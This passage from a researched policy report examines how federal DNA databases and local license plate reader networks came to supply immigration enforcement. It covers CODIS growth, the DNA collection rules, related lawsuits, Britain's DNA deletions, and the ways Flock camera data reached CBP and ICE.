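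The department imposed the order immediately and without public comment, according to the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). There were reasons to reconsider the technique. Anderson notes that the methods the Bureau used to protect the 2020 census produced anomalous results and delayed publication. But APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), published in August, predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. It also reports that the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey of households, has been delayed indefinitely.

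Unlike section 1402, the order does not give any other agency access to individual answers. It leaves open most decisions about the detail and noise in published tables, so its effect depends on what the Bureau does next. Coarser tables would make it harder to pick out a small group on a map, but would provide less information about rural places and minorities. Publishing detailed figures without noise would make it easier to identify people, even from tables that contain no names.

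Most federal records about people come under the weaker rules of the Privacy Act of 1974. That law forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without written consent, with some exceptions. One exception allows any "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record, provided the agency has published a notice describing that use. An agency can therefore widen its uses by publishing a new notice, and people can comment on the change but cannot refuse it.

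Tax and health records became the main subject of dispute in 2025, when the Internal Revenue Service gave immigration authorities taxpayers' addresses and the federal health department gave them data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., blocked the tax sharing. The next month a judge in California allowed the health department to share basic details, such as addresses, about some enrollees. Both cases were still in court in early 2026. The officials involved argued that existing law already allowed the transfers, so unlike Capt they did not ask Congress to repeal anything.

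## How did DNA databases built for violent offenders come to hold people never charged with a crime?

Congress set up the FBI's national DNA database to catch murderers and rapists by comparing DNA from crime scenes with the DNA of people already convicted. By December 2025 it also held more than 3.3 million profiles of federal detainees, most of whom immigration agencies had held under civil law. As with the wartime census, this happened mostly because people with power over the rules changed them, rather than because anyone broke them. Here, though, the changes came in small steps over 26 years.

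The database is part of CODIS, the Combined DNA Index System. Each profile in it lists how many times a short sequence repeats at each of 20 places in a person's DNA, as counted by a laboratory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DNA Testing in Criminal Justice* (2016), CODIS software searches profiles from convicted offenders, arrestees and crime scenes to generate leads.

### From convicted murderers to anyone in federal custody

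Congress authorized the FBI to run the national DNA index in 1994. At first the profiles came mainly from the states, each with its own law on whose DNA to take. A 2000 law began federal collection, largely from people convicted of serious violent crimes, and made it a crime to refuse to give a sample. In 2001 Congress added more violent offenses, along with attempts and conspiracies to commit them (Department of Justice, 2008). In 2004 it added every felony.

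All these laws still required a conviction. The DNA Fingerprint Act of 2005, which became law in January 2006, dropped that requirement. It went further than any state's law by letting the Attorney General collect DNA from anyone under federal arrest, for any crime, and from noncitizens "detained under the authority of the United States". The second group includes people held only for civil immigration violations. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in Briggs v. Mullin, a suit by four protesters whose DNA federal agents took, points out that the law covers an arrest for littering in a national park.

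In December 2008, a Justice Department regulation required federal agencies to take DNA from the people they arrested or detained if they also took fingerprints. Until then, collection had been permitted but not required. The regulation exempted lawful visitors, people briefly held at a port of entry and people intercepted at sea. It also let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) skip other detainees if sampling them was not feasible.

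In March 2010, Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano used the fourth exception to exempt noncitizens in civil immigration proceedings who faced no criminal charges, including juveniles, from DNA collection, according to a later department investigation. This kept most immigration detainees out of CODIS for ten years. But she made the exemption because resources were short, so the case for it would be weak once collection became less expensive.

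Pressure to end the exemption came partly from the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints. In *OSC Urges CBP to Immediately Begin Collecting DNA Samples from Criminal Detainees* (2019), it announced that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had failed for years to follow the collection law. Two months later, the Justice Department proposed removing the fourth exception. Human Rights Watch (2019) objected that the change would violate the privacy of hundreds of thousands of people, including children and asylum seekers.

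The Department of Justice received more than 41,000 comments, most of them apparently from an ACLU campaign, and adopted the rule unchanged in March 2020. Its *DNA-Sample Collection From Immigration Detainees* (2020) presents the rule as a modest change that moves the power to grant exceptions from one cabinet officer to another and imposes no costs, but it also estimates the cost of collecting about 748,000 more samples a year. The rule is a good example of function creep in Koops's sense, although the department could fairly say that it created no new duty, because the duty dated from 2008 and the authority from 2005.

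### How fast the detainee index grew

The FBI stores these profiles in a "detainee" index, which it counts within the offender index. *Raiding the Genome* (Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology, 2024; web page updated August 2026) tracks the detainee index from 23,212 profiles in August 2016. The index grew by only one or two thousand profiles a year until 2020. Conference slides by Grossweiler (2021) put it at 144,958 in July 2021. By December 2025 it held 3,345,692 profiles, 995,123 of them added in the previous twelve months.

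The rest of CODIS also grew, but more slowly. *National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025* (Pryor, Ranka and colleagues, 2025) compiles counts from FBI publications and the research literature, and its offender column includes detainees.

| Date | Offender profiles | Arrestee profiles | Crime-scene profiles | Investigations aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 441,181 | none listed | 21,625 | 1,573 |
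| December 2006 | 3,977,435 | 54,313 | 160,582 | 45,364 |
| December 2012 | 10,086,404 | 1,332,721 | 446,689 | 190,560 |
| October 2021 | 14,836,490 | 4,513,955 | 1,144,255 | 587,773 |
| February 2024 | about 17 million | about 5 million | about 1.3 million | about 680,000 |

Georgetown calculates that detainees rose from about 0.2 percent to more than 17 percent of the offender index. The 17 percent figure seems to leave arrestees out of the total. ISHI's *CODIS and NDIS Update 2026* (2026), a notice for a forensic DNA conference, counts over 26.5 million offender profiles, which would make the detainees' share about 13 percent.

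Most of these people faced no criminal charge. Wyden (2025), a Democratic senator, cites reporting that 97 percent of the noncitizens whose DNA the government collected were in CBP's custody under civil authority. The Justice Department replies that the distinction between detainees and arrestees is largely artificial, since crossing the border illegally is usually a crime that prosecutors could charge. But under that reasoning, the government can put someone in a criminal database based on a charge that no prosecutor has filed.

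It is less clear which agency took the samples in 2025, because Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) doesn't publish a figure. CBP's records show that it sent the FBI DNA from about 75,215 people that year, and Georgetown subtracted this from the index's growth to estimate that ICE may have supplied as many as 919,908 profiles. That is probably too high. According to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database*, the FBI had a backlog of 1.8 million samples at the end of fiscal 2024, so some of the 2025 growth may be older CBP samples that the laboratory processed that year. The estimate also implies more than 2,500 samples a day, while WIRED reported that ICE's arrests were approaching 1,500 a day in July 2026. Some of the difference could be people whom CBP arrested and ICE then held.

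### Children and US citizens

According to DHS documents, routine DNA collection applies to people aged 14 to 79. CBP records that Georgetown obtained and WIRED reviewed show that, over about a year from January 2025, the agency sent the FBI the DNA of 492 children under 14. Of these children, 21 were five years old, 32 were six and 33 were seven. The youngest was a four-year-old from Mexico whom CBP processed in El Paso and sent back. Earlier records had shown DNA collection from more than 133,000 children and teenagers.

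When WIRED asked about the children, DHS pointed to a separate program that tests whether an adult and a child are related. That program doesn't explain why the children's DNA went to the FBI. ICE has also been taking DNA from families at its detention center in Dilley, Texas. Members of Congress who visited in May 2026 said officials gave conflicting reasons for this. ICE said it knew of no assessment of how the practice affects privacy or civil rights.

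CBP sent the DNA of between 1,947 and 2,131 US citizens to CODIS from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from an earlier release reported by Reason (2025). The law allows this if agents have arrested the citizen for a crime. Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology's *Raiding the (U.S. Citizen) Genome* (2025) argues that agents regularly did it without that authority, and for about 40 people CBP recorded no justification. A CBP official told The Hoya (*GU Law Group Alleges DHS Illegally Collected Citizens' DNA*) that the agency had used every resource to identify who was entering the country and keep out smugglers and traffickers.

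If Georgetown is right about the citizens, their cases clearly broke the rules, unlike the rest of the growth. Collecting DNA from a six-year-old under a policy that starts at 14 also broke the rules, unless an officer had a reason to make an exception. But these cases are a small part of the total, and the index would still have held more than three million people if the rules had always been followed.

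### Maryland v. King and the meaning of identification

The government's legal case depends on a 2013 Supreme Court decision. Police in Maryland had arrested Alonzo King for assault in 2009 and swabbed his cheek for DNA. His profile matched evidence from an unsolved 2003 rape, and a court convicted him of it. King argued that the swab was an unreasonable search because the police had no reason to suspect him of the rape at the time.

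The Court ruled five to four for Maryland. It treated the swab as a booking procedure, much like fingerprinting, and said that identifying someone in custody includes learning their criminal history as well as their name. The majority reasoned that a link to an unsolved rape, for example, would help jailers judge whether a prisoner is dangerous and help judges decide whether someone they release on bail is likely to flee.

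Maryland's law covered only people arrested for serious offenses, and the state could not process a sample until a judge had confirmed probable cause. If the case ended without a conviction, the state had to destroy the sample and the profile. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the police had known who King was all along. The match came nearly four months after his arrest, too late to help with booking.

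The same objection is stronger against federal immigration detention, where none of Maryland's limits applies. According to the Briggs complaint, the FBI takes at least six months to return results, by which time many detainees have left custody. Agents sometimes already know who the person is. *He Was Leaving the U.S. CBP Demanded His DNA Anyway* (Mohamed, 2026) describes the case of Ronald Genao-Díaz, who pleaded guilty after he was prosecuted for refusing a sample. CBP agents had already verified his fingerprints, passport and national ID when he refused.

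The 2020 rule gives a purpose that has little to do with identifying a detainee. Some commenters had pointed out that people entering the country for the first time can't have left DNA at an American crime scene. The Justice Department answered that the benefits include "a permanent DNA record that may match to DNA evidence from a later crime". King concerned what a person in custody might already have done, and a record kept to match future crimes can't inform a decision about bail.

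In March 2025, an ICE attorney emailed a deputy official who had asked for advice about testing families. The attorney wrote that the "primary purpose" of the collection authority was to build "a national DNA database for solving crimes". Georgetown's Stevie Glaberson says the email undermines the identification rationale. The email is weaker evidence than Glaberson suggests, because the attorney was contrasting crime-solving with tests of family relationships and was not discussing King. The rule had also listed solving crimes among its aims in 2020. Still, the attorney described the program much as its critics do.

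A court might uphold the program anyway. *DNA Collection in Immigration Custody and the Threat of Genetic Surveillance*, a California Law Review note that opposes the 2020 rule, concedes that the rule's differences from Maryland's law are probably a weak basis for a constitutional challenge. The Justice Department cites courts in California and Colorado that refused to confine *King* to laws like Maryland's. *The Department of Homeland Security Is Unlawfully Collecting DNA*, an article in Lawfare, argues that the collection is unlawful.

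### The swab in the freezer

The FBI keeps the physical sample as well as the profile, and the sample poses the greater long-term risk. A profile is a list of 20 measurements. It can link someone to a crime scene or suggest that a close relative was there, and some studies have inferred ancestry or medical information from it, but it contains only what the laboratory recorded. The sample contains the person's whole genome, so what it can reveal depends on the technology available to analyze it. The same is true of the footage in Rochester's body-camera archive.

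In 2017 the FBI raised the number of DNA locations measured for a CODIS profile from 13 to 20, partly because the extra locations make it easier to recognize relatives. Congress did not vote on the change. A laboratory can add the new measurements to an old profile only if someone has kept the DNA sample.

The Justice Department says profiles disclose no traits or disorders, and that federal rules restrict the use of samples to identification. In United States v. Kriesel, the federal appeals court for the western states allowed the government to keep a man's blood sample to check any future match. The government admitted it had never found a wrong match between a profile and a stored sample. It also said it had an interest in using technology that did not yet exist. Judge Reinhardt, dissenting, noted that the law permits "law enforcement identification purposes" without defining them, so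 later officials could read the phrase more broadly.

The police can also check a match by taking a new sample from the suspect instead of using the old one. So the argument for accuracy justifies keeping samples only when the police might be unable to find the person again, which could well happen if the government has deported them.

Getting a profile deleted is difficult. Federal law requires the FBI to delete an arrestee's profile after an acquittal, a dismissal or a failure to bring charges, but the arrestee must first obtain a certified court order and send it in. Someone arrested for impeding a federal officer and never charged would have to wait five years, until the deadline for charges had passed. According to the complaint, the law does not address destroying the DNA sample. Wyden wrote that the government had not explained how immigration detainees could have their records deleted,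 and it is unclear whether they can.

### What the collection has solved

The government's strongest example is Rafael Resendez-Ramirez, the "Railway Killer". Immigration officers caught him and returned him to Mexico eight times between January 1998 and June 1999, while he was committing murders across the United States. He left DNA at a murder and sexual assault in August 1997, but left no fingerprints that identified him until December 1998. If officers had compared his DNA with that evidence, they could have held him and saved several lives.

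The Resendez-Ramirez case is a good argument for checking detainees against unsolved crimes. It is a weaker argument for the current program, because with a six-month wait he would have been back in Mexico before the result arrived. Rapid DNA machines, which produce a profile at the booking station, could solve that problem. The case also gives no reason to keep the DNA of a detainee who matches nothing, so keeping it has to be justified by the argument about later crimes.

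The overall figures show that a larger database helps solve more cases. The FBI had counted about 28 aided investigations for every 100 crime-scene profiles by December 2006, and about 52 by February 2024. Time explains some of the rise, since evidence can match someone years after a crime. The FBI has now counted more than 776,000 aided investigations, but that total doesn't show how many leads ended in a conviction or how many came from detainees.

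The only match count specific to detainees comes from a May 2021 ICE presentation, which listed 69 confirmed matches under the heading "FUN FACTS". The matches came from samples submitted in roughly the previous six months and involved crimes ranging from homicide and sexual offenses to burglary and car theft. ICE had collected 16,392 samples in about seven and a half months, so the rate was roughly four matches per thousand samples. Some of those matches may have solved terrible crimes, and there will have been more matches since. The index holds more than three million profiles, so the government could publish a much better figure, but it has not done so.

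Commenters also argued that immigrants commit fewer crimes than citizens. The Justice Department answered that the rule, like fingerprinting, covers everyone in a category without estimating how likely they are to offend. That answer doesn't explain why this category should be in the database. A rule covering every driver or every newborn would be just as neutral and would help solve more crimes.

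### The lawsuits so far

The four plaintiffs in Briggs v. Mullin are US citizens whom federal agents arrested at protests outside an ICE facility in Broadview, Illinois, in the autumn of 2025. Prosecutors never charged two of them and dropped the case against a third. A judge dismissed the charges against the fourth, Dana Briggs, after watching video of the arrest. The plaintiffs argue that taking their DNA violated the First and Fourth Amendments, and they want the government to destroy their samples and delete their profiles. DHS says the law requires it to take DNA from people arrested for federal crimes. The government had moved to dismiss the case by October 2026, according to CBS News' *Chicago DNA lawsuit used as case study in new "genetic surveillance" report* (2026).

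George Retes, an Army veteran, has sued separately over a DNA swab agents took after detaining him in a raid on the California cannabis farm where he worked as a guard. The Independent reported that Georgetown and two immigration groups also sued DHS in June 2025 for records of the program. Neither the Briggs case nor the Retes case would by itself settle whether the government may keep the DNA of noncitizens in civil detention, whose profiles make up nearly all of the index.

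People stopped at the border may have a narrower complaint, that officers broke the existing regulation. Dingell and Raskin (2026), two members of Congress, wrote about Kevin Larson, a 68-year-old Canadian with no known criminal record who was on his way to a protest in Michigan. CBP officers apparently refused him entry and took his DNA under threat of jail. The regulation still exempts people from DNA collection if they are held at a port of entry while officers decide whether to admit them, provided no further detention or proceedings follow. If this exemption covered Larson, the officers violated the regulation.

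### Britain deleted its records

Until 2001, police in England and Wales generally had to destroy the DNA of acquitted people. A law that year let them keep it, and a 2003 law let them take DNA from anyone arrested for a recordable offense, which includes most crimes that can lead to prison. The database soon held DNA from more than four million people, and a court later forced Britain to scale it back.

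In 2001 police in Sheffield arrested an 11-year-old boy, known in the case as S, for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. They also arrested Michael Marper for harassing his partner, and prosecutors dropped that case after the couple reconciled. Both asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA. The police refused, and the British courts sided with them.

In S and Marper v. United Kingdom (December 2008), all 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber ruled that keeping the records violated the right to private life. They objected that the power was "blanket and indiscriminate" because it applied regardless of the offense or the suspect's age and had no time limit. They were especially concerned about the physical samples, because nobody could foresee what later science might extract from them.

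The Labour government responded to the ruling with a law that would have kept most unconvicted adults' profiles for six years, but its successor never brought that law into force and replaced it with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Under the 2012 act, police must normally destroy the physical sample within six months, even if the person is later convicted. If someone is arrested for a minor offense but not convicted, police delete the profile after searching it once against unsolved crimes. If someone is charged with a serious offense but not convicted, police may keep the profile for three years, and a court can add two more. Police keep convicted adults' profiles indefinitely.

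By 2013 the authorities had deleted about 1.77 million DNA profiles of innocent adults and children and destroyed about 7.75 million DNA samples, according to the Home Office. The sample count is larger because it includes samples from people with convictions. In the following years, roughly 60 percent of new crime-scene profiles still matched someone in the database, probably because the people removed were less likely than convicted offenders to have left DNA at a crime scene.

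Legislators in both countries had lawfully changed the databases' purpose, so better enforcement of the existing rules would have protected few of the people in them. Britain reversed course because a court outside its own legal system found the rules themselves unlawful, and it took nearly five years to comply. Americans have no such court to turn to. Britain's reversal was also only partial. In Gaughran v. United Kingdom, in 2020, the same European court found that Northern Ireland's police had violated a man's rights by keeping his DNA profile indefinitely after a conviction for drunk driving.

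## By what routes did license plate records reach immigration agents?

City and county police collected license plate records to find stolen cars and suspects. Immigration agents mostly got them without any change in the rules on collection, through the sharing settings in the software or from local officers who could already search it. The DNA database, by contrast, grew because Congress and the Justice Department changed the rules on whose DNA to collect.

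University of Washington researchers call three of the routes the front door, the back door and the side door. The front door is direct sharing by the cameras' owner, the back door is access the owner did not explicitly authorize, and the side door is a search by an authorized user on an agency's behalf. The other known route is a list of wanted plates that ICE fills, which involves no search.

### How Flock's sharing settings work

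A Flock customer can keep the license plate reads from its cameras to itself, share them with named agencies one at a time, or open them to every police agency within a certain distance, in the same state, or nationwide. A customer turns on the nationwide setting, called National Lookup, by ticking a single box, according to Flock documentation cited by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights. Shops and neighborhood associations can share their reads with the police, but Flock says they can't search police cameras.

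When an officer searches nationwide, the software checks every camera that customers have opened to the national network, including those in school parking lots, and the officer doesn't choose among them. Blake Hitchcock, a police lieutenant in Carrollton, Georgia, explained this to reporters for *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026), an investigation by the education news organization The 74. He also gave a good reason for allowing nationwide searches. In 2020, Carrollton officers used Flock cameras to rescue a one-year-old kidnapped at gunpoint about 60 miles away.

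Police agencies often agree to share license plate records without much thought. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compared them in The 74 to grandparents who approve every friend request on Facebook.

### Direct access for Border Patrol and ICE

In July 2025 the University of Washington researchers began sending public-records requests to 48 law enforcement agencies in Washington state that they knew used Flock. They asked each agency for the log of its own searches, the log of outsiders' searches of its cameras, and its sharing settings. By October, 35 had sent records. Five cities refused to release the log of outsiders' searches, arguing that it was not a public record because nobody at the agency had reviewed it. For 21 agencies the researchers could compare the list of sharing partners with a log of who had searched.

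At least eight agencies had shared license plate records directly with Border Patrol, the branch of CBP that looks for people who have entered the country unlawfully. They were the Benton County Sheriff's Office and the police in Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima. The researchers obtained logs of outside searches from six of these agencies, and the logs from all six included Border Patrol searches.

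A single employee can give immigration agents access to license plate records. The 74 found that the campus police chief's administrative assistant at the Huffman school district, northeast of Houston, granted Border Patrol access to the district's plate readers in May 2025.

Access given to another federal agency can also help immigration agents. *Reported*, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's dated record of press coverage, describes how an analyst at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives improperly used the Flock system in Richmond, Virginia, to help an immigration investigation after people escaped from an ICE detention center. Richmond then blocked federal access and said that the employee who had allowed it no longer worked for the department.

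ICE has also had a direct login to plate reader systems from other vendors. Police in Nampa, Idaho, use readers from Rekor and Motorola, and Idaho Statesman's *ICE, other federal agencies had access to Idaho city's license plate readers* reports that ICE signed an agreement with the city's police on October 9, 2025. In June and July 2026, ICE and the Drug Enforcement Administration together ran more than 100 searches there. Idaho law allows plate readers only for investigating crimes and traffic accidents and for finding missing or endangered people, but being in the country without permission is generally a civil matter.

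Lieutenant Chad Shepard said Nampa's police had audited the federal searches and found no problems. Asked about the limit to crimes, he referred the newspaper to ICE. By August 20 the department had ended all federal access, citing public anger and a different part of the state code, under which only an agency's own authorized staff should have the data. A day or two later it cut off more than 500 police departments around the country.

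ICE also has a commercial source of plate records. Reason's *How ICE Is Watching Your Thanksgiving Drive* (2025) describes Mobile Companion, a phone app that scans a plate and uses data from Motorola to find earlier sightings of the car across the country. The app can combine these sightings with driver's license, marriage and voter registration records. Materials advertising the app mention the ICE division that deports people, rather than the one that investigates crimes.

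### Border Patrol searches that no one had explicitly authorized

Border Patrol searches appeared in the logs of ten Washington police departments that had not listed the agency as a sharing partner: Black Diamond, Centralia, Chehalis, East Wenatchee, Eatonville, Ellensburg, Grandview, Mukilteo, Prosser and Renton. Dozens of Border Patrol users ran thousands of searches between at least May 9 and August 24, 2025, covering thousands of networks. Some users gave reasons that suggested a criminal case, such as narcotics trafficking, while others typed "immigration" or just "targeting".

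Renton's sharing settings didn't match its logs. The city's list of partners included no federal agency and nobody outside Washington state, yet Border Patrol searched its cameras. The list also included 91 other organizations whose networks Renton's officers could search, but the department's log recorded searches of up to 6,511 networks. The log gives only the number of networks, so the researchers couldn't tell which they were, or whether they were public or private. All but two of the agencies whose records they could compare had searched more networks than they listed.

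National Lookup probably explains much of this. A department that had opted in would share with every other participant, including agencies that might not appear on its list of individual partners. But the records didn't show which departments had opted in. NPR's Kaste (2025) reported in *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data* that Ryan Rutledge, Renton's deputy police chief, denied that his department had clicked a box to give federal agencies access. A Flock spokesperson replied that the company had never opted an agency into sharing it had not chosen. NPR later corrected that statement. In June 2025, Flock had admitted to San Diego officials that their police data had mistakenly become available to other California departments.

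The undisclosed pilot program that Flock blamed for the Colorado case in August 2025 was with CBP. The company first said CBP had sent individual sharing requests, which many departments had accepted. That account doesn't fit the ten Washington departments, whose lists had no such entry. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, then acknowledged limited pilots with CBP and with Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of ICE, which he said were for fighting human trafficking and fentanyl distribution.

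Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) now gives dates for the pilots. CBP's ran from May 9 to August 24, 2025, the same period as the Border Patrol searches in the Washington logs. The page also says that in August 2025 Flock put federal agencies in a separate category, removed them from statewide and national lookup, and limited them to one-to-one sharing. Federal agencies must therefore have been in those lookups before.

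Most likely, some departments had turned on National Lookup to share records with other police, and Flock then gave Border Patrol access to the same records without telling the departments. That would let Flock say it overrode nobody's settings, and let the departments say they never agreed to share with Border Patrol. If so, a purpose limit failed because the vendor added a new member to a group that customers had already agreed to share with.

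Only the Kittitas County Sheriff's Office and the police in Mount Vernon and Olympia had logs with no Border Patrol searches and no searches that the researchers classed as immigration-related. The researchers say that all three gave access only to agencies in Washington state, but their appendix shows that Kittitas County also shared with out-of-state agencies and the US Postal Inspection Service. The Kittitas County log covers only July 2025.

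Mount Vernon and Olympia fit the description, and their logs run from January to July. But Renton, Prosser and Lynnwood also listed no out-of-state partners, and their logs contained immigration-related searches. Police in Kent, Washington, also searched Mount Vernon's network in July 2025 and gave the reason as "HSI assist". So sharing only with in-state agencies doesn't seem to be enough to prevent immigration-related searches.

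### Local officers who searched for ICE

ICE can get plate records without any access of its own by asking an officer with access to search for them. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* described more than 4,000 such searches by state and local police, based on a log from the police department in Danville, Illinois. Officers across the country could search Danville's cameras, and the log recorded the reasons they typed, including "ICE", "ICE WARRANT" and "illegal immigration". NextShark's *ICE gained backdoor access to nationwide license plate camera network* gives the period as June 1, 2024, to May 5, 2025.

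Searches with reasons mentioning ICE took place under both President Biden and President Trump, but all the searches that explicitly gave "immigration" as the reason came after Trump took office in January 2025.

The 4,000 figure is only a rough measure of help to ICE. It includes searches with a potential immigration focus as well as those that federal agents requested. It also leaves out many searches. The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE* points out that the log shows only those that reached Danville's cameras.

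Immigration agents were getting plate records through local officers before Flock became successful. The ACLU's Jay Stanley recalls that the group's Northern California branch described in 2019 how ICE got records from Motorola's plate database, partly through friendly local officers. In June 2025, agents from HSI and other agencies emailed police mailing lists in Washington state to ask for Flock searches, and officers from several departments ran them, according to a local blog that the University of Washington Center for Human Rights cites.

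One officer's search can reach records from many cities. On May 23, 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches with the reason "ICE", each covering 89 networks. The searches appeared in the logs of at least ten other Washington agencies, whose cities had no part in the decision. The researchers say the searches almost certainly broke state law. In California, The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) found that the log of Riverside County's data included searches ten agencies had run for ICE, although state law prohibits such sharing.

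### Searches that reached school cameras

More than 100 public school systems have bought Flock devices, usually to protect students or investigate problems such as vandalism and speeding on campus. The Alvin school district, south of Houston, has 30,000 students and eight Flock cameras. The news outlet The 74 analyzed a month of the district's logs, from December 2025 to early January 2026, and found that more than 3,100 police agencies had run over 733,000 searches that included the district's cameras. Thirty of those agencies gave immigration-related reasons for 620 searches.

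The district's settings seem to have blocked its own officers, but not outsiders, from searching for immigration purposes. Searches for civil immigration reasons, such as finding someone who is in the country unlawfully, were more than twice as common as those about immigrants suspected or convicted of crimes.

Several departments confirmed they had been helping federal agents. Hitchcock said Carrollton's officers would assist with an immigration case "no questions asked". Other departments' answers make the count uncertain. A department in Little Elm, Texas, said a detective had picked "immigration" while helping with a sex crimes case and a terrorism case. Police in Texas City called their entries a clerical error. One deputy in Grant County, Indiana, ran 238 of the 620 searches, giving a reason that included the word "Test". The sheriff's office would say only that those searches were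 part of a confidential investigation.

The officers in these logs did not single out schools; their nationwide searches included the school cameras. Curtis Phillip, a police lieutenant in Mesquite, Texas, said there was no efficient way to leave school districts out. But people in Alvin who accepted cameras for student safety had little reason to expect searches by the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission.

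### Local officers with immigration powers

That commission's officers had also taken on immigration duties. Section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets ICE make agreements with state and local agencies, whose officers can then perform certain immigration duties under federal supervision. The program has grown by 600 percent during Trump's second term, according to The 74. In August 2025 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, enrolled nearly 800 of the state's wildlife officers.

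404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports searches recorded in the January 2026 log of Ball State University in Indiana. Florida wildlife officers had run 38 searches marked as immigration, each covering more than 5,000 networks. Nine other agencies, including the Texas Department of Public Safety and the Tennessee Highway Patrol, had also run immigration searches. A spokesperson for Governor Ron DeSantis said the wildlife agency's work with ICE was not unusual because all of Florida's state law enforcement agencies have 287(g) agreements.

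These agreements make some side-door searches lawful. A Washington officer who runs a plate for a civil immigration case breaks state law, while a Florida wildlife officer who does the same may be carrying out an assigned duty. ICE agents don't need to ask the Florida officer for a favor, because that officer already does both police and immigration work. But an agreement in Florida doesn't override the law of the state where the camera stands, and a city in Indiana wouldn't learn from it that Florida's wildlife police now have a second reason to search its cameras. Stanley told 404 Media that the program's growth had made the debate over whether federal agents can access Flock data "almost moot".

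In the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026), a Florida state police official said that ICE calls about a person it wants to arrest and the car that person drives. The official checks where and when the car has appeared, so that agents know when to expect it. He said officers needed to know of some criminal activity before searching for anyone, but also that he would run a plate if ICE showed him a deportation warrant. ICE agents issue those warrants themselves in civil cases, without a judge.

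ICE says it has cooperative agreements with state and local police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, the Washington Examiner reports. Texas has many cooperating agencies, but some searches of its cameras come from other states. In the 2026 logs of Kyle, Texas, the Texas Observer found at least 117 immigration-related searches by 18 outside agencies in ten states.

### What the logs showed in New York and San Francisco

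New York's Local Cops, Local Crimes Act, by contrast, banned formal and informal cooperation with ICE on civil immigration matters from August 25, 2026. That day the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2026) and LatinoJustice PRLDEF, a civil rights group, released a report on earlier searches. They found explicit ICE-related searches by police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga, some of them labeled as civil immigration matters.

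The two groups also suspect the State Police, the New York State Intelligence Center and the police in Lancaster of hiding immigration searches behind generic reasons. The evidence for this is weaker because it rests on patterns in the searches. The searches in the report came before the ban took effect, so they don't show whether the police are obeying it. The state attorney general's new Office of Immigrant Trust must enforce the law, but S.T.O.P. points out that the office can act only on searches it can see.

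In San Francisco, searches for outside agencies went through two intermediaries. On June 17, 2026, Police Chief Derrick Lew told the city's police commission that a routine audit had found 299 improper searches over about a year. The department had authorized the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a "fusion center" that passes information between local, state and federal agencies, to search its camera records. Mission Local (2026) reports that the center let a federally funded group in Sacramento, the Western States Information Network, use that access at night. The network then ran searches for outside agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the Idaho and Oregon state police.

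California bars police from giving plate data to agencies outside the state, but the analysts apparently didn't know this. Piedmont Exedra's *Flock Safety denies that feds directly accessed San Francisco's camera system* (2026) reported Flock's account that its system had worked correctly and that authorized users had broken the state's rules. That account seems fair, since the San Francisco police had chosen to share data with the center.

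The audit is poor evidence that plate records reached ICE. None of the 299 searches cited immigration, and neither ICE nor its parent, DHS, was among the federal agencies the police identified. Lew's officers said the searches made up only 0.005 percent of the year's total, which implies a total of about six million. But one of those agencies was the IRS, which had sent ICE the addresses of some 47,000 people in 2025, so a record obtained by one federal agency might be passed to another.

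An earlier breach in the same city did involve ICE. Mission Local reports that the San Francisco Standard found out-of-state agencies had searched the city's data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025. According to EFF, at least 19 of those searches were marked as related to ICE.

### The FBI list that ICE fills

Hotlists are another possible route. Maass (2026), in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, showed that one of the lists police can choose from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the "Immigration Violator" file, serves ICE. Only ICE may add or maintain records in this file, unlike the others.

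The file covers people deported for drug trafficking, firearms trafficking or serious violent crimes, and foreign-born people who have violated some part of immigration law, including some with only an administrative warrant from ICE. ICE can add a car's plate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a person in the file may be driving the car. Once a local Flock administrator selects the file from a drop-down menu, the local police get an alert whenever one of their cameras reads a plate in the file. According to Flock, ICE gets no alert. The local officers can call ICE or stop the car themselves.

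A department can therefore look for immigrants on ICE's behalf continuously without anyone entering a reason. The police in Sparks, Nevada, list immigration enforcement among the prohibited uses of their plate readers, but records show that they use the file. EFF filed dozens of records requests, and 13 agencies had answered by June 2026. Some had the file switched on, others had it off, and agencies in Abington, Massachusetts, and Akron, Ohio, refused to say whether it was on.

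EFF argues that using the file is immigration enforcement. This is right for people whose only violation is civil, but less clear for someone deported after a violent crime, because returning without permission is a federal crime. The Flock menu lets police choose only whole lists, so they can't use it to get alerts for the second group alone. Turning the file off takes a moment, but EFF notes that somebody can turn it back on just as easily.

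### Flock's answer

Flock Safety says its customers own their data and decide whom to share it with. It says it has no contract with ICE, doesn't work with it, and never sells customer data or shares it on its own initiative. It also says sharing with federal agencies is off by default and happens only if the customer explicitly allows it. Since January 2026 an administrator has been able to turn off all federal sharing with one switch. Flock has some federal customers, including national parks, military bases and veterans' hospitals. It says it ended all its federal pilots in 2025 and will not run new ones.

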